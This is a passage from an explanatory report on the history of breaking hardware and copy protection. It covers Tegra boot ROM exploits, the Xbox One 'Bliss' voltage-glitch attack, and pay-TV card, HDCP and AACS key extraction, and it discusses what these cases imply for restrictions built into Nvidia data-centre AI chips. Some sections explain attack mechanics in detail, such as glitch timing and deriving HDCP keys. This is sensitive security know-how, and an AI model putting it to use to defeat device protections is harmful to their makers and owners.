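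Nintendo had more success against sellers. In May 2020 it sued several resellers of Team Xecuter's products in the United States. That October, American prosecutors announced charges against three alleged members of the group. One of them, the Canadian Gary Bowser, pleaded guilty in 2021. A court sentenced him in February 2022 to 40 months in prison, and he agreed to pay Nintendo $10 million in a separate civil case.

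The prosecution disrupted a business that had to advertise, take payments and ship goods, but hackers could still use what they had learned. Other manufacturers copied the modchips, and the free software that followed had no central seller to sue. Nintendo's legal action probably reduced the number of modified consoles, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how many there would have been without it.

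### The Tegra X2: another flaw in the same mode

Nvidia introduced the Tegra X2 in January 2016. Tesla used it in driver-assistance computers, and Magic Leap used it in an augmented-reality headset. When Nvidia responded to the Switch flaw in 2018, it said the X2 and later chips were "not affected by this issue", as quoted in G5 Cybersecurity's *Security Notice*.

The X2 was vulnerable to glitching anyway. *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* describes a hidden bootloader that Nvidia used for factory testing and disabled with fuses in finished products. Glitching the chip turned this bootloader back on and allowed arbitrary code to run with the highest privileges. This made it possible to extract the boot ROM and the keys for decrypting later stages. The equipment was cheap and easy to buy. Nvidia repeated the experiments and confirmed the result, but said that all its newer Tegra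 chips had countermeasures.

To use that attack regularly, someone would have to fit a small circuit to each device. Elise Amber Katze (2025), who had previously worked on hacking the Switch, presented a more convenient attack in *Making the Magic Leap past NVIDIA's secure bootchain* on 29 December 2025. The project began in mid-2024, after a friend complained that Magic Leap was shutting down the servers its headsets needed for activation, which would make working devices nearly useless.

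Katze started with the headset's bootloader, which Magic Leap had based on source code that Nvidia makes available. Katze exploited a mistake in how that code unpacked storage images, without being able to see Magic Leap's modified version. Another mistake let altered software survive a restart. Both mistakes were in software that could be replaced, so Katze went on to the boot ROM.

The method was much the same as for the Switch. Katze glitched an X2 development kit to copy its boot ROM, read the code and found a flaw in the USB recovery mode. Exploiting this flaw was harder than exploiting the X1's, because it gave access to memory only through the USB controller. After several failed approaches, Katze got code running at the highest privilege level. Katze reported that the flaw affects every Tegra X2 and cannot be patched, and that the attack also works on the computers for Tesla's Autopilot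 2 and 2.5.

This talk came almost ten years after the chip's introduction, but Katze's work took at most about eighteen months. Few hobbyists had much reason to attack the X2 before then, since no popular games console used it, so the long delay is poor evidence that its boot ROM was strong. Katze also had an unusual motive, which was to keep devices working after their maker had lost interest in them.

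### What this means for data-centre chips

Nvidia also makes most of the chips that companies use to train AI models, so its record is relevant to proposals to build restrictions into those chips. It twice shipped devices' permanent code with an exploitable flaw, even though that code had to be secure against the device's owner. Both times, the flaw was in a recovery feature that the factory needed and owners could access.

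These two cases do not provide a failure rate, because hackers chose the chips to open particular products and people rarely publish unsuccessful searches for flaws. Nvidia had released the X2 two years before anyone published Fusée Gelée, so the second case does not show that Nvidia ignored the lesson of the first. A data-centre graphics processor also starts differently. It is normally a component in a server and does not have a recovery port like the Switch's.

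A more direct connection is a small processor called Falcon, which Nvidia has used in its graphics chips for many years. The Switch's security processor is built around one. In *Je Ne Sais Quoi*, published on 19 November 2021, hexkyz and SciresM (2021) described how they had broken this security processor, after starting with the Switch in 2018. Nvidia's *Security Notice* (2021) followed that month in response to published research on Tegra chips, and the dates suggest that this was the research.

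The notice lists four generations of graphics processors as exposed, from Maxwell to Turing, alongside the Tegra chips. According to NVD's *CVE-2021-23201*, the official record of one of the flaws, an attacker might be able to generate code that the processor accepts as valid. INCIBE's *CVE-2021-23219* (2021), which covers a related flaw, lists Nvidia's DGX-1 and DGX-2 AI servers among the affected products. Research that began with a games console therefore led to the discovery of a weakness in data-centre hardware.

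In its notice, Nvidia also said that its Ampere generation, then its newest, was not affected, and that customers who shared a graphics processor through virtualisation were safe. It said an attacker needed elevated privileges and direct access to the chip. INCIBE rates the related flaw at only 4.1 out of 10. But such ratings rest on the assumption that the owner is the victim. If the chip's security is meant to restrict its owner, the owner is the attacker and has those privileges from the day of purchase.

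None of this is direct evidence about the generations after Ampere. In 2016 Nvidia was already discussing a different processor design for its future security hardware, and the newer chips may be much more secure. They have also had far less attention from hobbyists. A student could afford to ruin a $300 Switch, but a current data-centre processor costs tens of thousands of dollars.

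## The Xbox One: twelve years before a public hardware break

Microsoft released the Xbox One on 22 November 2013, more than three years before Nintendo's Switch. Hackers published a flaw in the Switch's boot ROM within fourteen months of the console's launch. Nobody published a way past the Xbox One's boot ROM until March 2026, when the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen took control of the first model with two voltage glitches.

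Much of what outsiders know about the design comes from Tony Chen's 2019 talk. Chen joined Microsoft in 1997, helped found its online gaming service and moved to console security in 2011, according to his Microsoft staff profile, *Tony Chen*. His material was six years old by then, but according to 3mdeb's notes, no public audience had seen it before.

In his abstract, Chen claimed that the Xbox One and the PlayStation 4 were the first consoles to go almost six years without anyone cracking them for piracy or cheating. This overstated the PlayStation 4's security, because hackers had already published kernel exploits for older versions of its software. No comparable break of the Xbox One was public at the time.

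### A design drawn from earlier failures

Chen's team assumed that the console's owner controlled everything outside the main chip, and wanted an attack to cost that owner more than ten games. Meeting that target depends on the cost of repeating an attack, which can be far lower than the cost of inventing it. 3mdeb's notes mention a group that bought several Xbox consoles, stripped a chip layer by layer, and mapped where to drill to destroy its protection. The notes do not identify the chip. Someone who has such a map, which takes a laboratory to make, may need only a drill to repeat the attack.

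Most of the design counters methods hackers had used to beat earlier Xboxes. The first Xbox sent its secret key across the circuit board, so for the Xbox One, Microsoft and AMD put a separate security processor on the same piece of silicon as the main processor. (3mdeb calls it a separate chip, but *Platform Security processor (AMD PSP)*, by Emily, Torus and tuxuser, describes it as a self-contained core on the main chip.) Only code running on this core can use the console's keys, and the rest of the system has to send it requests.

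Microsoft also limited how long each key was available. One key, shared by all consoles, protects the first bootloader, and only the boot ROM can use that key. Each later stage gets only the keys it needs and loses them when it hands control to the next. An attacker who takes over a late stage therefore cannot get the keys used by earlier ones.

On the Xbox 360, one glitched comparison was enough to start an altered bootloader. The Xbox One keeps a record of what it has started. According to 3mdeb, the security processor stores a hash of each boot stage in special registers, like those in a TPM, the standard security chip for PCs. In a TPM, a register with the value *r* changes as follows when a program *m* starts:

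*r*′ = *H*(*r*, *H(m)*)

The final value depends on every program in the sequence and on their order, and software cannot reset it without a restart. The RE//verse abstract for Gaasedelen's talk refers to a "morphing key tree", which suggests that Microsoft derived later keys from values like these. If so, a console made to accept an altered bootloader would still calculate the wrong keys and be unable to decrypt the next stage.

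Xbox 360 owners had also restored old software, in some cases because a bootloader did not check the fuses. On the Xbox One, the security processor enforces the fuses itself. Chen's list of parts the main chip must not trust also included the optical drive, which pirates had exploited on the Xbox 360.

On the first Xbox, a bug in one game gave an attacker control of the whole machine. The Xbox One's hypervisor keeps three operating systems separate. One runs games, another runs apps such as the web browser, and a small host system manages both. The system's program files are in read-only packages. The console checks these packages at start-up, and an update replaces them whole. An attacker who alters the running system therefore loses the changes at the next full restart.

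### Making the chip hard to glitch

The Xbox 360's reset glitch relied on a reset line, a signal that slowed the processor, and contacts that showed how far start-up had progressed. Microsoft removed all three from the Xbox One, according to *How the Xbox One Was Finally Hacked After 12 Years*, a detailed retelling of Gaasedelen's talk on the security blog The CyberSec Guru. The Xbox One has no reset pin that an attacker can use, and its clock can't be slowed from outside. Its boot ROM has numbered codes for reporting progress, but Microsoft turned them off with fuses.

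Random pauses hide the timing further. Gaasedelen found 37 of them during start-up, which make up about half of the roughly 300,000 instructions the ROM executes.

The designers also prepared for glitches that hit their target. Thirteen checkpoints maintain a running hash and halt the console if the code has skipped a step or run out of order. Error-correcting bits in the silicon protect each instruction as the processor fetches it. The first bootloader needs two valid signatures made with different algorithms, according to Semiconductor Engineering, so an attacker would have to skip both checks.

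An attacker who did gain control would still be confined to a small part of memory. The security processor contains a memory protection unit, a circuit that limits which parts of memory a program can use. The boot ROM divides its memory into twelve regions. For example, the code that reads flash memory can use only its own. On the Switch, by contrast, an attacker who took control of the boot ROM could immediately read the chip's keys.

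Microsoft was openly proud of the Xbox One's security. In his 2018 talk *Hardening With Hardware*, David Weston, the company's director of operating-system security, repeated an old Microsoft maxim that your computer is no longer yours once someone else has unrestricted physical access to it. He added, "We aspire to do more", and listed glitch protection among the features of the Xbox One X, a later model. In 2020 he called the Xbox One "the most secure product Microsoft has ever produced", as quoted in OpenCritic's *The Xbox One, Once Dubbed Microsoft’s “Most Secure Product Ever”*.

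### What hackers reached before 2026

The first public exploits got into the operating system that runs the console's apps. On 31 March 2017, unknownv2 (2017) published *Microsoft Xbox One 10.0.14393.2152*, which describes how to run code in that system through the console's web browser, using bugs that other researchers had already reported. The author warned that this was not enough to start a program file.

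In July 2024 Emma Kirkpatrick and Lander Brandt, who call themselves carrot_c4k3 and landaire, released Collateral Damage, which took over the kernel of the system that runs the console's apps. *Collateral Damage CVE-2024-30088 Privilege Escalation* (carrot_c4k3 and landaire, 2024) used a flaw in the Windows kernel, on which Microsoft had based the console's software. It also worked on the newer Xbox Series consoles. It depended partly on timing and sometimes failed, which made the console crash and restart.

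The hypervisor contained this attack. De Meo reports in *Xbox Series X New Kernel Exploit Collateral Damage Released Online* that one of the exploit's developers said it was not a jailbreak, because owners already controlled the same environment in developer mode, an official setting for running their own apps. The exploit did not let owners play pirated games.

Signature checks still limited hackers inside the apps' system. Xbox One Research's *A few things have happened since the last news recap* (2024) recounts how hackers tried to run PowerShell, Microsoft's command-line program. The main program started because Microsoft had signed it, but it failed to load several outside libraries that Microsoft had not signed. The hackers got around this with another signed Microsoft tool, which compiles and runs code supplied as text.

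Microsoft patched the kernel flaw and withdrew the app that attackers had used to reach it.

A separate exploit reached the games' operating system. On 9 July 2024, Xbox One Research released a saved game for *Warhammer: Vermintide 2* that ran the group's code inside the game. The game allowed scripts to call low-level functions, which the group described as a feature as much as a bug. Because the fault was in the game, the exploit did not depend on the console's software version.

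The exploit gave control of only one game's process, but that was enough to copy other games out. The console decrypts a game for the process that runs it. With Collateral Damage, the hackers put a second game where *Vermintide 2* normally kept temporary files and loaded its licence. Their code inside *Vermintide 2* could then read the second game's decrypted files.

An update stopped this, apparently by blocking a process from opening two games. The hackers then had the process close its own game first. To their surprise, the game kept running, and the process could open another. They also found that the function for opening games did not check whether the calling code had special privileges. This second method worked on one or two versions that had blocked the first, and the hackers thought it might work on later versions if someone found a new way in.

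The isolation therefore protected the hypervisor, the host system and the security processor's keys, but not the contents of games. People could copy and study game files, but neither exploit let the console play the copies.

### Finding the moment to strike

When Gaasedelen began in early 2024, he knew the original Xbox well but had never glitched a chip. The boot ROM was the obvious target because Microsoft could replace everything above it.

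Gaasedelen could not see what the chip was doing, so he measured the current it drew. A processor's power consumption varies slightly with the operation it is performing, and the measurements revealed a rough pattern of activity and pauses. He then found a point very early in start-up where the ROM checked whether the fuses permitted progress codes. After hundreds of automatic restarts, a brief drop in voltage caused an error in this check, and the codes appeared. They showed him how far the ROM got each time, and so what later glitches disturbed, but did not give him control of anything.

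He still had to deal with the random pauses. Suppose that each pause varies by a typical amount *σ*, independently of the others. After *n* pauses, the uncertainty about when an instruction will run is

*σ*√*n*

After 37 pauses, the timing uncertainty is about six times that from one pause. But an attacker who can detect an event shortly before the target can start timing from that event, so only the pauses between the two add uncertainty. Gaasedelen used signals that the chip could not avoid producing, such as the small changes in power when it read its fuses and the traffic when it requested data from flash memory, and the random delays would have been much more effective without them.

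### Two glitches in one start-up

The boot ROM has to copy the header, or opening section, of the first bootloader from flash memory before it can check the bootloader's signatures. The owner controls that memory and can put anything there. This is normally harmless because the console rejects a header that Microsoft has not signed, but Gaasedelen attacked the copying, which happens before that check.

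A copying routine uses many of the processor's registers, which are small stores for the numbers the processor is working on. The routine first saves the registers' old values and the address where the processor should continue afterwards. It then fills the registers with the data it is moving, and restores the saved values when it is done. Gaasedelen's glitch disrupted the restoring step, so the registers still held his data from flash memory, and the processor used one of these numbers as the address of its next instruction.

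This would have completed the attack on many older devices, but on the Xbox One Gaasedelen was confined to the compartment for reading flash memory, where he could only rearrange existing code. He therefore needed an earlier glitch to stop the ROM from creating the compartments.

The ROM sets up the twelve memory regions in a loop and then switches on the memory protection unit. A glitch during the loop made the processor leave it early and skip the instruction that switched the unit on. Evidently the checkpoints did not catch this. With protection off, the second glitch could send the processor straight to a program hidden in the header. That program took over the security processor by altering saved data belonging to the chip's most privileged mode.

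Gaasedelen named the combined attack Bliss. Skipping the memory protection changed the conditions for the second glitch, so he had to search for its timing again. This took millions of automatic restarts and wore out several flash chips. The CyberSec Guru reports that he relied heavily on AI tools to write emulators of the boot ROM and its connections, which let him simulate attacks without a large set of test equipment.

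Bliss takes control before the ROM checks a signature or derives the later keys. Gaasedelen read out the fuses and used the chip's cryptographic hardware to decrypt the later bootloaders. As on the Switch, an attacker can then alter every program that loads afterward. Keys that depend on hashes do not prevent this, because an attacker in control from the first stage can enter the hashes of genuine software while running something else. Microsoft cannot correct the flaw with an update.

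### Odds and cost

Once the attacker has found the right settings, each glitch succeeds about 1% of the time, according to Semiconductor Engineering, so both succeed in about one start in 10,000. Each search for those settings took Gaasedelen between about 100,000 and several million restarts. iGuides' *Xbox One впервые взломали* ("Xbox One hacked for the first time") instead reports about one success per million starts.

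The waiting times fit odds of one in 10,000 better than odds of one in a million. The CyberSec Guru says the attack usually succeeded within one to thirty minutes. With odds of one in 10,000, an average wait of ten minutes implies about 17 attempts per second, which is possible if the chip restarts soon after each failure. At the same speed, odds of one in a million would mean an average wait of almost 17 hours. The lower odds may describe the search rather than the finished attack.

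Repeating Bliss requires a cheap microcontroller, a few wires and delicate soldering. The parts cost far less than Chen's $600, so Microsoft eventually missed its target on the first model, at least if the owner's time isn't counted. Gaasedelen expects that better settings could reduce the wait to seconds. But TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* described the attack as impractical for widespread use, and nobody has yet packaged it for people without Gaasedelen's skills.

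### Only the 2013 model

KitGuru reports that Gaasedelen limited his claim to the original console. Bliss does not work on the One S, the One X or the Series consoles, whose chips divide the security work between two processor cores. By the end of 2014, Microsoft had also enabled circuits that detect sudden voltage drops.

This date leaves some doubt about how many consoles are vulnerable to the attack. The word "enabled" suggests that the first consoles may have had inactive detectors. If Microsoft then activated the detectors in later consoles of the original design, Bliss may work only on consoles made in about the first year.

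Gaasedelen suspects that an attacker could glitch the code that reads the detectors, but he has no plans to try. Tom's Hardware and TechSpot raised the possibility of a modchip. As of early October 2026, no modchip or extension of the attack to the later models appears to be public.

| Milestone | Public break | Time from release |
|---|---|---|
| First public unsigned code on a retail unit | Collateral Damage, July 2024 | About 10 years 8 months |
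| First unrepairable break | Bliss, March 2026 (2013 model only) | About 12 years 4 months |
| Cheap or widespread use | None known by October 2026 | More than 12 years 10 months |

The first row is the most debatable. Counting the March 2017 browser exploit would reduce its figure to three years and four months, although that code could not start a program of its own. Developer mode does not count because Microsoft permitted it, just as Sony permitted OtherOS on the PlayStation 3.

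### Better engineering or little demand?

In 2005 Steil criticised Microsoft for giving Linux users, hobbyist programmers and pirates a common target. The Xbox One's developer mode separated these groups by letting registered owners install their own apps, including emulators for old consoles, without defeating the console's security. In an online discussion of the Tom's Hardware article, one commenter recalled a Microsoft developer saying that the company intended this to keep hobbyists from working with pirates. This account is second-hand, but it is consistent with Steil's criticism.

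Another commenter complained that developer mode limited the available memory, required identification and excluded consoles that Microsoft had banned. Even so, Windows Central's *The original Xbox One has reportedly been jailbroken* noted that some of the community saw no need to hack the console.

Pirates could also get most of the same games on a PC, often in better versions. A commenter on Hacker News concluded that a lack of interest in hacking the console had protected it better than any of Microsoft's security measures.

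Developer mode and PC releases do not fully explain why the Xbox One went unhacked for so long, and its engineers deserve some of the credit. Microsoft opened developer mode to the public only in 2016, and began routinely releasing its own new games on PC the same year. For the console's first two and a half years, hobbyists had no official way to run their own code, and pirates had more reason to break its security. Hackers had publicly run unsigned code on both the first Xbox and the Xbox 360 within thirteen months of launch, but they did not do so on the Xbox One. However, it also sold less well than the PlayStation 4 and so attracted less interest from the start.

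The 2024 exploits are better evidence of good engineering. Hackers found bugs in the Windows kernel and in a game, but did not compromise the hypervisor. Similar bugs had given them full control of a console in 2003.

The time successful attackers spent is another measure. Gaasedelen spent about two years, roughly ten times as long as Grimdoomer spent on his attack on the Xbox 360's hypervisor. The comparison is crude, because Gaasedelen was learning to glitch as he went and neither man necessarily worked full time. Two years is still much less than the twelve that passed before a public hardware break. Someone with the same ability who had started at launch might have succeeded by about 2016, or somewhat later without the AI tools and published glitching research available in 2024. Engineering probably explains why the quick attacks failed, while weak demand explains much of the ten years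 before Gaasedelen started.

A record of failed attempts would be the best way to test this. The engineering deserves most of the credit if several skilled groups spent years on the boot ROM and gave up, but less if hardly anyone tried. Hackers rarely publish their failures, but Microsoft could say how long its own testers worked on the chip and what they found. Offering the same large reward for breaking each of several consoles would also help, because attackers would then have the same motive for each.

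Comparing the Xbox One with the PlayStation 4 does not show why the Xbox One lasted longer. The PlayStation 4 had more exclusive games, no developer mode and different security, and any of these could explain its earlier break.

Bliss is a partial test of demand, because the published attack solves the hardest part of the engineering problem for the 2013 model. Modchips for the Xbox 360 appeared in the same month as GliGli's reset glitch, but nearly seven months after Gaasedelen's talk there still seem to be none for the Xbox One. This suggests that few people want one now, although demand may have been higher when the console, now almost thirteen years old, was new.

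## Pay-TV cards, HDCP and AACS: copy protection for video

Weak demand for hacks probably helped the Xbox One go unbroken for twelve years. Demand for pirated pay television was strong enough that pirates could make a living from breaking its protection. A console hacker has to get unsigned code running, whereas someone who wants free television needs only a decryption key, and a key copied from one decoder can work in thousands of others.

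Two later systems protect high-definition video in the home. HDCP encrypts the picture in the cable to the screen, and AACS encrypts films on Blu-ray discs.

### How a pay-TV card releases viewing keys

A satellite sends the same scrambled signal to everyone within range, so the broadcaster has to control who can unscramble it. *Copyright and DRM* (2020), a textbook chapter by Anderson, describes the usual arrangement. A set-top box unscrambles the picture, and a smartcard, a plastic card containing a tiny computer, supplies the box with keys. The broadcaster transmits entitlement control messages (ECMs) along with the programme. If the subscriber has paid, the card combines several of these with a master key *K*:

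*CW* = MAC(*K*; *ECM<sub>1</sub>*, *ECM<sub>2</sub>*, *ECM<sub>3</sub>*, *ECM<sub>4</sub>*)

MAC is a keyed hash that nobody can calculate without *K*. Its output is the control word *CW*, which unscrambles about half a second of video before the card has to supply the next one.

Every box needs the same control word at the same moment, so the cards share a master key, *K*. A pirate who reads *K* out of one card can make any number of others, whereas a thief who breaks into a bank card can rob only one account.

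Broadcasters cancelled a subscription by transmitting an order for that card to stop working. Hobbyists used blockers to keep the order from reaching the card. Broadcasters could have regularly sent permission to each paying customer instead, but at about ten messages a second, reaching five million subscribers would have taken almost six days.

### How pirates copied the cards

*Tamper Resistance* traces much of the early interest in breaking pay-TV cards to *Star Trek*. Viewers across Europe had watched it on British satellite channels for years until it was suddenly encrypted in 1993. Broadcasters usually held the rights for only one or two countries, so nobody in Germany could buy access at any price. Ireland and Canada did not yet have laws against selling forged cards.

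Pirates learned to dissolve a card's packaging and place fine needles on the wires that carried data to its processor. Card makers responded by storing several keys or algorithms in each card and using only some of them at a time. When forgeries appeared, the broadcaster switched to a set the pirates had not seen. This worked until a researcher, Oliver Kömmerling, found that damaging part of the processor made it step through its entire memory, including the keys not yet in use.

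The makers next added a separate chip to do the decryption. This chip always computed the key for the current programme, and the main processor only controlled its release, so hackers tapped the wire between the two. After the makers moved the decryption circuit into the processor, pirates had to reconstruct the circuit from microscope images. By the late 1990s, some were paying commercial laboratories to do this.

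Someone broke one pay-TV system without a laboratory by recovering deleted files from a second-hand PC. The files contained the broadcaster's complete subscriber management system, including the master keys. Enthusiasts could then write software that imitated a subscriber card and ignored deactivation commands.

Pirates were typically selling clones within months of a new card's release. By mid-1995 Sky, the main British satellite broadcaster, was losing 5% of its revenue to forged cards, most of them sold by mail order from Dublin.

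### Replacing the cards, and fighting in between

Sky still collected the other 95%, and it could repair the damage by posting new cards to subscribers. The expensive circuits were in the set-top box, which subscribers kept. A card cost several dollars and a subscription usually brought in less than $20 a month, so broadcasters avoided replacing cards more than once a year.

Between card replacements, pay-TV operators used the broadcast to stop forged cards from working. One kind of ECM contained a short program for the card to run. Engineers bought pirate cards, looked for any calculation they handled differently from genuine ones, and made the control word depend on it, so the forgeries produced useless keys.

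A European system called Eurocrypt could also exclude individual cards. Suppose there are eight cards, grouped into pairs and groups of four, and each card holds its own key and the keys of its pair and its group of four. To exclude card 2, the broadcaster encrypts a new master key separately under the key shared by cards 5 to 8, the key shared by cards 3 and 4, and card 1's own key. Card 2 has none of those keys. A few more messages replace the group keys that card 2 held. Doubling the number of cards adds only one level to this tree of groups, so ten million cards need 24 levels, and the broadcaster can exclude one with fewer than fifty messages. It still has to find out which subscriber's key the pirates copied, and a pirate card may contain several.

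Anderson advised letting a pirate win customers before disabling his cards. The pirate would drive out his competitors in the meantime, and would lose his reputation when the cards stopped working. But a pirate left alone too long could become rich enough to be a lasting problem.

### DirecTV's "Black Sunday"

The best-known countermeasure came from the American broadcaster DirecTV. Hackers had learned to reprogram the H cards it shipped with receivers sold from late 1996 to early 1999. In an undercover operation described by the Department of Justice, American agents sold more than 3,500 pirate cards, which then had a street price of about $325 to $425. DirecTV shut those cards down in July 1999.

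The Register's *DirecTV attacks hacked smart cards* (2001) describes how DirecTV used its ability to rewrite cards over the air against hackers. At first it transmitted a program that looked for hacked code and damaged it, so hackers made their cards read-only. DirecTV then began sending a few bytes at a time to all H cards and reprogrammed its receivers to reject any card without those bytes, which meant hackers had to install each update themselves.

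By November 2000 DirecTV had sent 63 updates, and the hackers had realised that the fragments formed a program that could destroy their cards. On Sunday 21 January 2001, a week before the Super Bowl, DirecTV triggered the program, which wrote an endless loop into a part of the cards' memory that could be written only once.

Estimates of the number of cards disabled range from thousands to 100,000. Coding Horror's *Revisiting the Black Sunday Hack* repeats the latter figure without a firm source. A DirecTV spokesman called the operation "by far our most successful effort", according to Next TV's *DirecTV Drops Bomb Before the Big Game*. But piracy continued, since people who used a PC to imitate a card were unaffected and hacked versions of DirecTV's newer HU card were already on sale. Next TV's *Black Sunday Fix Is in for DBS Pirates* found dozens of websites advertising workarounds.

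Broadcasters gained the upper hand over pirates by making cards harder to copy and pursuing the people who sold copies. Card makers built secret algorithms into circuits so complex that only a few laboratories could copy them, and the industry hired many of those laboratories as consultants. One of the sellers, the British pirate Chris Cary, had paid a Canadian company $105,000 to reverse engineer Sky's card. Sky planted a spy in his Dublin sales office, brought a private prosecution against him, and had detectives track him to New Zealand after he escaped from an open prison.

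### HDCP: forty secret numbers in every device

Intel developed HDCP (High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection) to stop people from recording video as it passed from a player to a screen. Any two licensed devices had to be able to agree on a key the first time they were connected. *A Cryptanalysis of the High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System* (Crosby, Goldberg and colleagues, 2001) reported that the designers also wanted a circuit of fewer than 10,000 logic gates, so they avoided standard public-key methods and invented their own.

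Each device has a public list *v* of 40 bits, exactly 20 of them ones, and a secret list *u* of 40 numbers. When devices A and B connect, they exchange public lists. Each then adds up those of its own secret numbers that match the ones in the other's list:

*K* = *u<sub>A</sub>* · *v<sub>B</sub>* = *u<sub>B</sub>* · *v<sub>A</sub>*  (mod 2<sup>56</sup>)

The two sums agree because the licensing authority calculated every secret list from one master matrix *S*, a secret table of 40 by 40 numbers:

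*u* = *Sv*  (mod 2<sup>56</sup>)

In other words, a device's secret list is the sum of the 20 columns of the matrix that its public list selects.

A version with four numbers instead of 40 shows the weakness. Let the columns of the master matrix be (3, 1, 4, 2), (1, 5, 9, 6), (4, 9, 2, 7) and (2, 6, 7, 8). The authority issues keys to devices A, B and C:

| Device | Public list | Secret list |
|---|---|---|
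| A | 1 1 0 0 | 4, 6, 13, 8 |
| B | 0 0 1 1 | 6, 15, 9, 15 |
| C | 1 0 1 0 | 7, 10, 6, 9 |

To communicate with B, device A adds its third and fourth numbers and gets 13 + 8 = 21. B adds its first and second and gets 6 + 15 = 21, so both have the same key.

An attacker who has extracted these three secret lists can create a fourth device, with the public list 0 1 0 1, without seeing the authority's matrix. That public list equals A's plus B's minus C's. Since the authority made the secret lists by addition alone, combining them the same way gives the new device's secret list, (3, 11, 16, 14). The new device can then talk to A, because it adds 3 + 11 = 14 and A adds 6 + 8 = 14.

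On the real system, 40 devices are enough if their public lists are independent, meaning none can be made by adding and subtracting multiples of the others. Their secret lists give 40 × 40 = 1,600 equations, as many as the matrix has entries, and a desktop computer can solve them in seconds. Crosby and colleagues found by simulation that 40 random devices are enough 29.5% of the time, 44 are enough 94% of the time, and 50 are almost always enough. Because the devices reveal their public lists freely, an attacker can check for independence before opening any device.

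The designers planned for stolen keys by requiring players to refuse any public list on a blacklist. This did not stop an attacker who could generate new lists. The attacker's device could even send each player's own public list back to it, since players were not programmed to reject it.

Crosby and colleagues also noted that a manufacturer could buy 10,000 sets of keys for $16,000, so the authority was selling most of its master secret to every licensee. They estimated that standard cryptography would have needed fewer than 30,000 gates.

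### The prediction and the leak

The flaw was public knowledge nine years before anyone published the key. In August 2001, the Dutch cryptographer Niels Ferguson told a hacker conference that an experienced person could recover the key in about two weeks, but he withheld the details for fear of prosecution under American copyright law (IT World Canada, 2001). Crosby and colleagues presented their paper that November. Five years later, Princeton CITP's *HDCP Could Have Been Better* (2006) reported no sign that the film studios had changed their plans.

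In September 2010 someone anonymously posted the master matrix online. Intel tested it and confirmed it was genuine, according to Dark Reading's *Intel Confirms HDCP Encryption Key Leak*. Mastis (2010), in *Intel Confirms HDCP Master Key for Blu-ray Is Real*, reported that Intel believed someone had computed the matrix and no insider had leaked it. This fits the academics' prediction, though nobody has shown how the person obtained it.

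Replacing the matrix would have made new equipment incompatible with the televisions and players already in people's homes. Intel instead told Fox News, in remarks quoted by iClarified, that a pirate would have to build the key into a chip. It also argued that manufacturers would keep taking licences. Princeton CITP's *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak* agreed that manufacturers would keep taking licences but considered HDCP dead as a security measure. The post argued that HDCP had mainly served to control which electronics companies could sell their products.

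HDCP version 2 is a separate protocol, so the leaked matrix does not break it. But according to Cryptography Engineering's *A cryptanalysis of HDCP v2.1* (2012), readers' televisions were probably still running version 1. People had been copying film discs since 2007, so they no longer had to record films from a cable.

### AACS: discs that exclude a compromised player

AACS (the Advanced Access Content System) protected Blu-ray and its short-lived rival HD DVD, both of which went on sale in 2006. Its designers expected attackers to extract keys from players, so they let new discs exclude a player whose keys had leaked.

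A title key encrypts the film. Each player has a set of device keys, from which it can calculate many processing keys, and the disc contains copies of the title key locked with different processing keys. The player finds a copy it can open. To exclude a player, the licensing body AACS LA supplies disc makers with a new media key block, the data players use to work out their keys. An excluded player does the same calculation but gets a wrong key.

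AACS arranges its keys in a tree, as Eurocrypt did, so that a disc does not need a separate entry for every player. Finney (2007), in *Hal Finney on 'AACS and Processing Key'*, pointed out that satellite television had used the same general method, called broadcast encryption. A broadcaster can change the keys for everything it sends, but a disc keeps the media key block it was pressed with, so new AACS keys could protect only future discs.

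### Five months of broken keys

Attackers concentrated on PC player software, which had to hold its keys in memory that the owner could inspect. In December 2006 a hobbyist called muslix64 released BackupHDDVD, a program that decrypted a film if the user supplied its title key. Princeton CITP's *AACS Decryption Code Released* described the software as unimportant in itself but the first step in a meltdown of AACS, since others could now share title keys online.

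In February 2007 someone using the name Arnezami extracted a processing key. The hacker who devised the Xbox 360 timing attack later that year used the same name. The key should have opened only a few discs, but it opened every HD DVD and Blu-ray disc on the market because of a quirk in how the disc makers had chosen their keys, according to a Princeton CITP post that week. Later that month another hobbyist published a player's device keys, as Slashdot's *AACS Device Key Found* (2007) reported.

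All copies of a PC player shared the same keys, so revoking them to stop the attackers would also lock out every honest user. AACS LA therefore waited for the player makers to issue updates with new keys. The Los Angeles Times' *Hackers v Hollywood, Round 2* (2007) called revocation a "blunt instrument" because it affected people who had only watched the films they bought.

The first discs to exclude the leaked keys were due in shops on 22 May 2007. On 17 May SlySoft, a company in Antigua that sold copying software, released a version that could copy them. Princeton CITP's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007) concluded that SlySoft had extracted a key from a different player and kept it secret until AACS LA had blocked the others. A new processing key became public on 23 May.

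AACS LA could identify the new player without reverse-engineering SlySoft's software. A reader of the Princeton post explained that AACS LA could press a test disc that half of all players could open, see whether the software copied it, and halve the remaining candidates with each further disc. Ten discs could identify one player among a thousand. But under the licence, AACS LA had to give manufacturers 90 days' notice before blocking their keys, and every disc sold in the meantime would remain copyable.

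The outcome depends on two delays. If attackers need time *a* to extract a fresh key after each round of blocking, and AACS LA needs time *r* to block it, the share of new films that are secure on the day of release is

*a* / (*a* + *r*)

Princeton CITP's *Software HD-DVD/Blu-ray Players Updated* (2007) guessed that *a*, the time attackers need to extract a new key, would be about three weeks. With *r* at 13 weeks, the legal minimum, about 19% of films would be secure on release, and only until the next key came out. An attacker with a spare key reduces *a* to zero.

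Dedicated disc players were harder to exploit. According to Peter Eckersley's slides for the Chaos Communication Congress, the players' keys depended on extra data that PC drives did not read, so a key taken from a player would not work with an ordinary drive. This did little to protect the films, since the same discs also had to play on PCs.

### Discs and streaming in 2026

Hobbyists eventually settled on keys for individual discs. Krzyzanowski (2022), in *Content Protection*, counted 20,231 of them in a shared collection. Each key opens only one title, but AACS LA cannot revoke it because the disc never changes, so those films can be decrypted even in 2026. New discs can still exclude players known to be compromised, although in Anderson's view broadband had made discs much less important by 2020.

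Streaming companies can recover faster because a player has to request a key from a server for each film, and the company can refuse a device it no longer trusts at the next request. On many devices, protected hardware handles the keys so that the owner's software cannot read them. This makes extracting a key harder, but one success can still be enough to release a film, because a decrypted copy plays anywhere, whatever the server does afterwards. A viewer can also record what appears on the screen.

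Hardware-backed streaming is hard to assign a lifetime like a console's. A group with a compromised device has good reason to keep quiet, as SlySoft did, and the company can block that device without announcing it. Films may also leak while the hardware in most people's homes remains secure.

### Which designs allowed for being broken?

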